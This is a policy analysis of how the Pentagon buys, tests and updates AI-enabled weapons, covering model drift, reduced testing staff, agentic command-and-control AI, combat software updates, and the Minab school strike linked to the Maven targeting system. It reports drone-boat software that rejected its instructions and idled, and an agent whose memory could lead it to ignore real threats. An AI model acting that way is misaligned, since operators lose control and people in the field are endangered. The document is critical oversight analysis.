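The Software Acquisition Pathway is the Pentagon's main route for buying software. A program first plans how to buy, test, secure and support the software, then builds a basic working version and improves it in short cycles with its users. The Pathway also allows continuous authorization, so a program with approved security practices does not need new approval for every release. This suits the frequent updates that Lord and Patt recommend.

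In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Pathway also suits learned models. They followed two hypothetical programs, one for ordinary software and one for AI, through the required planning documents and decisions. At each step, they recorded whether the guidance for each need was explicit, partial or absent. The Pathway consistently supported cybersecurity and building software in separate parts. It gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it, and dealing with drift.

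Drift is a decline in a model's performance as the world changes. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tanks until the enemy starts welding metal cages over the turrets, and then recognizes only 60 percent. The software hasn't changed, so no new release prompts a test. A retraining trigger would solve this by specifying in advance how much decline requires retraining. For example, it might require retraining after any month in which the model misses more than 20 percent of the tanks that crews later confirm. Without a trigger, each program office has to decide for itself how much decline to accept, and an office that is short of money has a reason to wait.

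Other Pentagon documents fill some of the gaps, but program managers have to find them and work out how they apply. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a version of the Pathway for AI rather than creating a separate process. Their study covers the rules as of November 2025 and uses an imaginary AI program, so it cannot show how real programs handle retraining. A good team may monitor drift carefully without being told to, but a written trigger would help less careful teams and would take little effort to add.

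### Thirty days for a new model

In the January 9 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, Hegseth told the AI office to arrange with vendors for their latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The department is to make this a primary criterion when choosing models to buy. One project under the strategy, GenAI.mil, gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, mostly for ordinary work. The strategy keeps GenAI.mil separate from warfighting projects such as Swarm Forge, which develops new ways to fight with AI, and Agent Network, which builds agents for battle management.

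Hegseth wants speed mainly because he sees military AI as a race, in which forces should push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". The department's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* adds that Emil Michael, the official in charge of research, wants the department to match the pace of private AI companies so that commanders can make better decisions than their opponents. These are reasonable aims, and an outdated model can also get people killed. But Hegseth also asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without estimating either risk. This is probably true for an email assistant, but for a model that suggests targets, it depends on whether the faults or the delay would kill more people.

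The memorandum also calls for removing "blockers" in testing and certification, which could mean faster testing or less of it. It orders monthly figures on how fast the main projects deploy AI, as well as measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions. It does not specifically require error rates, so officials will naturally pay more attention to speed than to mistakes.

Security approval is the main practical obstacle to updating military software. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer reports that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. At the pace of Google's Gemini Flash releases in 2026, a model that took six months to approve could be about four versions behind by the time soldiers received it. The Army also needs a separate assessment for each setting, because approval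 for an office network does not cover a disconnected computer in the field. When one service has tested a model, the others do not have to accept its evidence.

Some of this work could be done faster with the same care. A Pentagon manual on testing AI requires the government to use test data that the contractor did not train on. If the services kept such a test set ready and agreed on its format, they could test each new model within days of its release and check for negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They would have to keep adding cases, since a supplier that learned what the set contained could train its models to pass.

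Congress also ordered a policy on AI security, including protection against tampering with models, within 180 days in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The act calls for a team to write standards and testing procedures for AI across the department. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements because they are law, but the act lets the department decide how demanding the tests will be.

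### Fewer people to check the tests

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The office went from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, and its budget fell by almost 80 percent, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that cites GAO's review. The services' test agencies run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves the plans and gives Congress an independent view of the results.

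The office also oversees fewer programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it had 173 on its list in May 2025 and later removed 90, partly because the Pentagon had canceled or merged some. That leaves 83 programs for 30 civilian posts, or 2.8 per post, up from 1.4. The remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more programs, weapons outside their expertise, or both, and that the office now had gaps in fields such as electronic warfare. The electronic warfare gap matters for updates because jamming is one of the conditions most likely to expose a fault that the developer's tests missed.

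Officials say the cuts save money and avoid duplicated work. In an August 2025 reply to Warren, the Pentagon said the cuts followed a "comprehensive internal review", but the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) complained that it had supplied no study and no estimate of savings. Schmidt and Guertin report that Pentagon leaders also argue a leaner workforce will force testers to innovate. However, Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were prompted in part by the testing office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project.

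GAO concluded that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) points out that this is a risk, not a confirmed harm. Confirmed cases will be hard to find because the people who would have documented the shortcomings are gone. The public may also hear of fewer shortcomings. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, August 2026) reported that DOT&E had taken its public reports off its website. The Pentagon said this protected operational security, but POGO, a watchdog group, found that the office had removed only the links and left the files online. The Pentagon could classify any details of a weapon's faults that would help an enemy and publish the rest.

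Schmidt and Guertin argue that the cuts came just as the Pentagon needed more testing. Its Replicator drone program awarded contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months, and a 2024 Defense Science Board study found testing falling further behind fielding. Both men had run DOT&E, so they have reason to defend it, but they also want to change how it works. They propose running automated tests on every software change, counting good evidence from developers' tests toward operational approval, and releasing updates in stages with quick rollback. Automated testing could eventually do much of the work of the lost staff. But Schmidt and Guertin describe the tools for realistic operational tests as little more than prototypes, so the Pentagon has cut testers before those tools are ready to replace them.

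They also argue that less testing can slow the adoption of new weapons, because soldiers hesitate to use equipment they don't trust. One example is the Patriot crew that held its fire in 2003 after mistakenly shooting down an American aircraft. An army that skips three months of tests saves no time if its troops then leave a new drone unused for six months because nobody can tell them how it performs under jamming.

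### Agents that change between updates

Re-testing after an update works only if people know when the system has changed. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing throughout development and use. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) doubt that current methods can deliver such testing. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. For example, testers assume that they can define the system's inputs, that it will behave the same way when they repeat a test, and that its parts will work together as they did separately.

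An agent can change without an update because it keeps a memory. Suppose an agent learns on Monday that one radar has given three false alarms, and by Friday ranks that radar's reports last. Its software still has the same version number, but it may now overlook a real attack that it would have reported on Monday. An agent can also choose its own sources and tools while it works, so it may rely on a database that was not part of the test.

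Long tasks make errors more likely too. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete only about 67 percent of 20-step tasks without an error (0.98 to the 20th power), assuming the errors are independent. In practice, a mistake at one step becomes the input for the next, so errors may cluster or grow. Testers who check only single answers could greatly overestimate how well the agent handles a whole plan.

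Richard and colleagues say the main weakness is in the reasoning from test results to use in the field. For example, developers might claim that an agent will never recommend a strike near a hospital, and cite 1,000 simulated cases in which it made no such recommendation. That result means little if the agent consults a different map in the field. Developers could more easily support a narrower claim by adding a separate, ordinary program that blocks any strike recommendation within 500 meters of a listed hospital, whatever the agent's reasoning. Testers could check that program thoroughly, although it would not protect a hospital missing from the list.

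The review covers documents and expert interviews, not trials of military agents, so it does not estimate how often good test results fail to carry over. Its most useful proposal is to give test results an expiry condition and make one person responsible for acting on it. A force could treat its tests of a targeting agent as valid for 30 days, or until the agent gains access to a new data source, and name an officer who must then have it retested or switch it off.

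## Combat experience with frequently updated weapons

War provides the strongest practical evidence for updating. Ukraine and Russia keep changing their drones and radios because each side soon learns to defeat the other's equipment. In 2024, the US Navy updated the software of warships under attack in the Red Sea. Frequent changes probably helped these weapons hit their targets. It is harder to find out whether they also made the weapons less likely to hit the wrong people, because armies count their successes more carefully than their mistakes.

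### Radios that last three months

A radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it, according to Lord and Patt, because by then Russian units have adjusted their jamming to it. A new weapon reaches its peak only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The Pentagon usually takes 12 months to approve software, about four times as long as one of these radios lasts. One fast official takes six weeks, which is still almost half the life of a radio.

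The GPS-guided Excalibur shell lost most of its effectiveness to jamming. If Lord and Patt's efficiency figures mean the share of shells that hit, the number of shells needed per hit rose from about 1.4 to about 17 within six weeks. The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments, describes a slower decline, in which the hit rate fell below 10 percent over months and Ukraine abandoned the shells in 2023. The difference matters because an army with six weeks to respond needs a much faster fix than one with six months.

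Software might not have protected Excalibur from jamming anyway. Its designers worked in the 1990s, when GPS was new and jamming was less sophisticated. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports that Western manufacturers have written patches to help some shells withstand jamming, and that weapons guided by lasers or terrain maps avoid the problem. A patch may help a GPS receiver reject some false signals, but it can't add laser guidance to a shell built without the hardware for it.

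### Drones with learned guidance

Jamming often cuts a drone's video link in the last part of its flight. With learned guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and a model keeps the drone on course after the video is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit that used to need five to ten drones per target would need one or two. Ukrainian developers prefer small models trained on small sets of images, partly because these are quick to retrain.

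That gain comes from adding the guidance, not from updating it later. Russia also has drones with learned guidance. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described one called the V2U, which carries a commercial Nvidia processor and can search for targets by itself. Much of what Ukraine learns about such drones comes from wrecks, which can reveal a new processor or antenna but are poor evidence of how often the Russians retrain the model. Ukrainian developers also have good reason to keep their own release dates secret. The cycle of jamming and reprogramming is therefore much better documented than the retraining of models on either side. The most useful evidence on updating drones is still Lord and Patt's comparison, in which units with their own programmers did more than twice as well as units that relied on a distant manufacturer.

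Automatic guidance also works less well when the model has to find the target itself. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Bondar's higher figures are easier to reach when a pilot has already chosen the target.

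### When a better drone hits the wrong vehicle

Most of the failures in these figures are misses. If a cheap drone crashes in a field, the unit can recover by launching another one and telling the programmers what happened. This is a sensible way to improve a drone, and waiting for a perfect one would lead to more Ukrainian deaths.

An update that improves accuracy can increase the harm from mistakes, even if it introduces no new faults. Suppose pilots launch 1,000 drones and aim 20 of them at the wrong vehicles. If 20 percent of drones hit what they are aimed at, they destroy 196 correct targets and four wrong ones. If an update raises the hit rate to 50 percent, they destroy 490 correct targets and ten wrong ones. The proportion of wrong hits stays at 2 percent, but six more wrong vehicles are hit. A commander who needs only 196 correct hits can avoid this extra harm by launching fewer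 drones.

Lord and Patt's efficiency figures would not reveal this because they don't include friendly fire, civilian deaths or drones that flew out of control. Public records that link such events to a particular update seem to be very scarce, but this scarcity is weak evidence of safety. A unit that has hit its own soldiers has little reason to publicize it, and a jammed link may prevent anyone from seeing the last seconds of a drone's flight. A civilian van hit near the front may even be recorded as a destroyed enemy vehicle.

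### Aegis in the Red Sea

The US Navy's updates in the Red Sea are better documented. On October 19, 2023, the destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen, where the Houthi movement had begun attacking ships. The Navy set up a round-the-clock watch to support its crews. According to Defense News (2024), ships sent in an account of each engagement, along with data from their radars and from Aegis, the system that controls their air defenses. Specialists and engineers from Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, then worked out what to change.

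The specialists first advised crews on tactics and settings, which crews could change without waiting for new software. Radar works poorly in the Red Sea's atmosphere, so the specialists worked hard to show crews how to set theirs up. They also suggested looking for the speeds typical of Houthi weapons instead of Chinese or Russian ones.

New software took longer, with fixes reaching the fleet in two weeks to three months, a Navy captain told Aviation Week (2024). Deployed ships received them first. Some fixes helped ships counter drones. Rear Adm. Wilson Marks, who led the analysis, said the fixes had greatly improved the ships' capability but would not describe them for security reasons. Lockheed Martin's *Aegis Leads the Way* (2024) dates the improvements to early 2024. Lockheed Martin (2025) later described a small update that was certified within days of the Navy's request and that crews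 installed over the air. WHRO reported that Navy programmers in Virginia were also constantly updating the software for ships' close-in defensive guns.

The Navy had the strike group of the carrier Abraham Lincoln, which was still training, test the Aegis changes before ships in the Middle East received them. This avoided the main problem with a staged rollout in combat, because the first crews to use the new version were not under attack. An army could do the same with a drone update if it kept some trained units away from the front.

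But Aegis had been in service for about 40 years by 2024, so its record that year is good evidence for updating a mature weapon quickly but not for fielding an unfinished one. Lockheed Martin made the same distinction while promoting faster updates, writing that when sailors face an incoming missile, "you cannot afford to be in a beta test". Similarly, a Navy admiral said in *Admiral* (Vergun, 2024) that the Red Sea crews had to get every engagement right.

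In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. The Navy keeps its changes to Aegis secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they made such a mistake more or less likely. Settings that help a ship detect unfamiliar threats could also make it more likely to treat a friendly aircraft as a threat. The Patriot's broad criteria had that effect in 2003, when a battery shot down a British Tornado.

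### Drone boats that failed in tests

Several of the Pentagon's newest systems failed in 2025 before they reached combat. Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California that July. While officials worked on a software fault, another company's boat rammed it and jumped over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain, who survived, into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error.

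More than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped working during a Navy exercise in May, The Wall Street Journal reported that November. The software had rejected its instructions and idled the boats as a precaution. Sailors warned afterward that people could die if the company did not correct the problem. Idling may be the safest response on an empty test range, but a stopped boat is a hazard in a shipping lane and an easy target in combat.

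Anduril replied that its method is to test constantly, fail often and correct the faults quickly. This is a good defense of what happened off California, because the Navy found the faults before it had to rely on the boats, and each failure gave engineers something specific to fix. But the same argument would have supported more testing before fielding, and it doesn't show that combat units should discover the faults. The Journal also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed or missed their targets. That failure was tolerable because the soldiers could switch to another drone.

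### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Human Rights Watch (2026) could not verify the toll because Iran had shut down the internet and researchers could not safely speak with witnesses.

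Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighboring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military. The missiles therefore probably went where planners had sent them, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

The school building had once been part of the compound. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, Iranians fenced it off, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it military, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used that label without checking it against current images. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

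That last detail comes from a Bloomberg investigation that Torpey (2026) summarizes in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, although it was unclear why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

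Other software may have given a warning. Sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says these alerts appeared in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one system while Maven's users were looking at another.

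### What an update could have prevented

If these reports are right, the strike had at least five causes, and software could have removed only some of them:

| Reported cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The database listed the school as military | Correct one record |
| The analyst's remarks stayed in a separate system | Connect the two systems |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Block any target without a recent image, with no easy way to override the block |
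| Users trusted Maven to catch outdated records | Add such a check, or teach users that Maven does not have one |
| Nobody on the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site | Hire more reviewers and require their approval |

Correcting the record would have taken only a tiny data update, with no retraining, but nobody made the correction in the six years or more after the analyst noticed the changes. Fast updates are of little use if the person who finds an error can't report it to someone who can fix it.

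Palantir later improved the software by adding features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. They may well prevent another Minab, but they were added after the people in the school had been killed. The pace of the war also left little time for a fix. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 in the first month, so a feature that took a month to write would have come too late for all of those strikes.

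People could have checked the first day's targets by hand. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to compare each target with a recent satellite image, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or 17 hours each for ten people. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Senator Kaine's office (2026) describes the targets as coming from preselected lists, which suggests that planners could have done at least some of this work before the war began.

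### An investigation that nobody has published

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Nearly everything the public knows about Maven's role comes from anonymous officials, who may want to shift blame to a contractor or to each other. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people, all on condition of anonymity. Palantir also has an interest in the outcome. There is better evidence for the outdated label than for Maven's role, because anyone can compare satellite images of the site.

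A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". President Trump first blamed Iran, then acknowledged in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible.

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. But Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while American forces were still striking Iran. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced that review and was taking time because the failures went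 back years. That may justify delaying a final report, but it doesn't explain why officers planning the next strikes could not see the early findings.

No American rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article. Central Command would not have needed new software to pause only its strikes on fixed sites that nobody had checked against a recent image and continue the rest of the campaign.

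Maven's longer record gives little reason to assume that its updates have made strikes safer. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and under 30 percent in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84 percent. Those figures are old, and newer versions may be much better. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where the error came from a database. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the system's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The increase alone does not show that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

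Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers don't build them.
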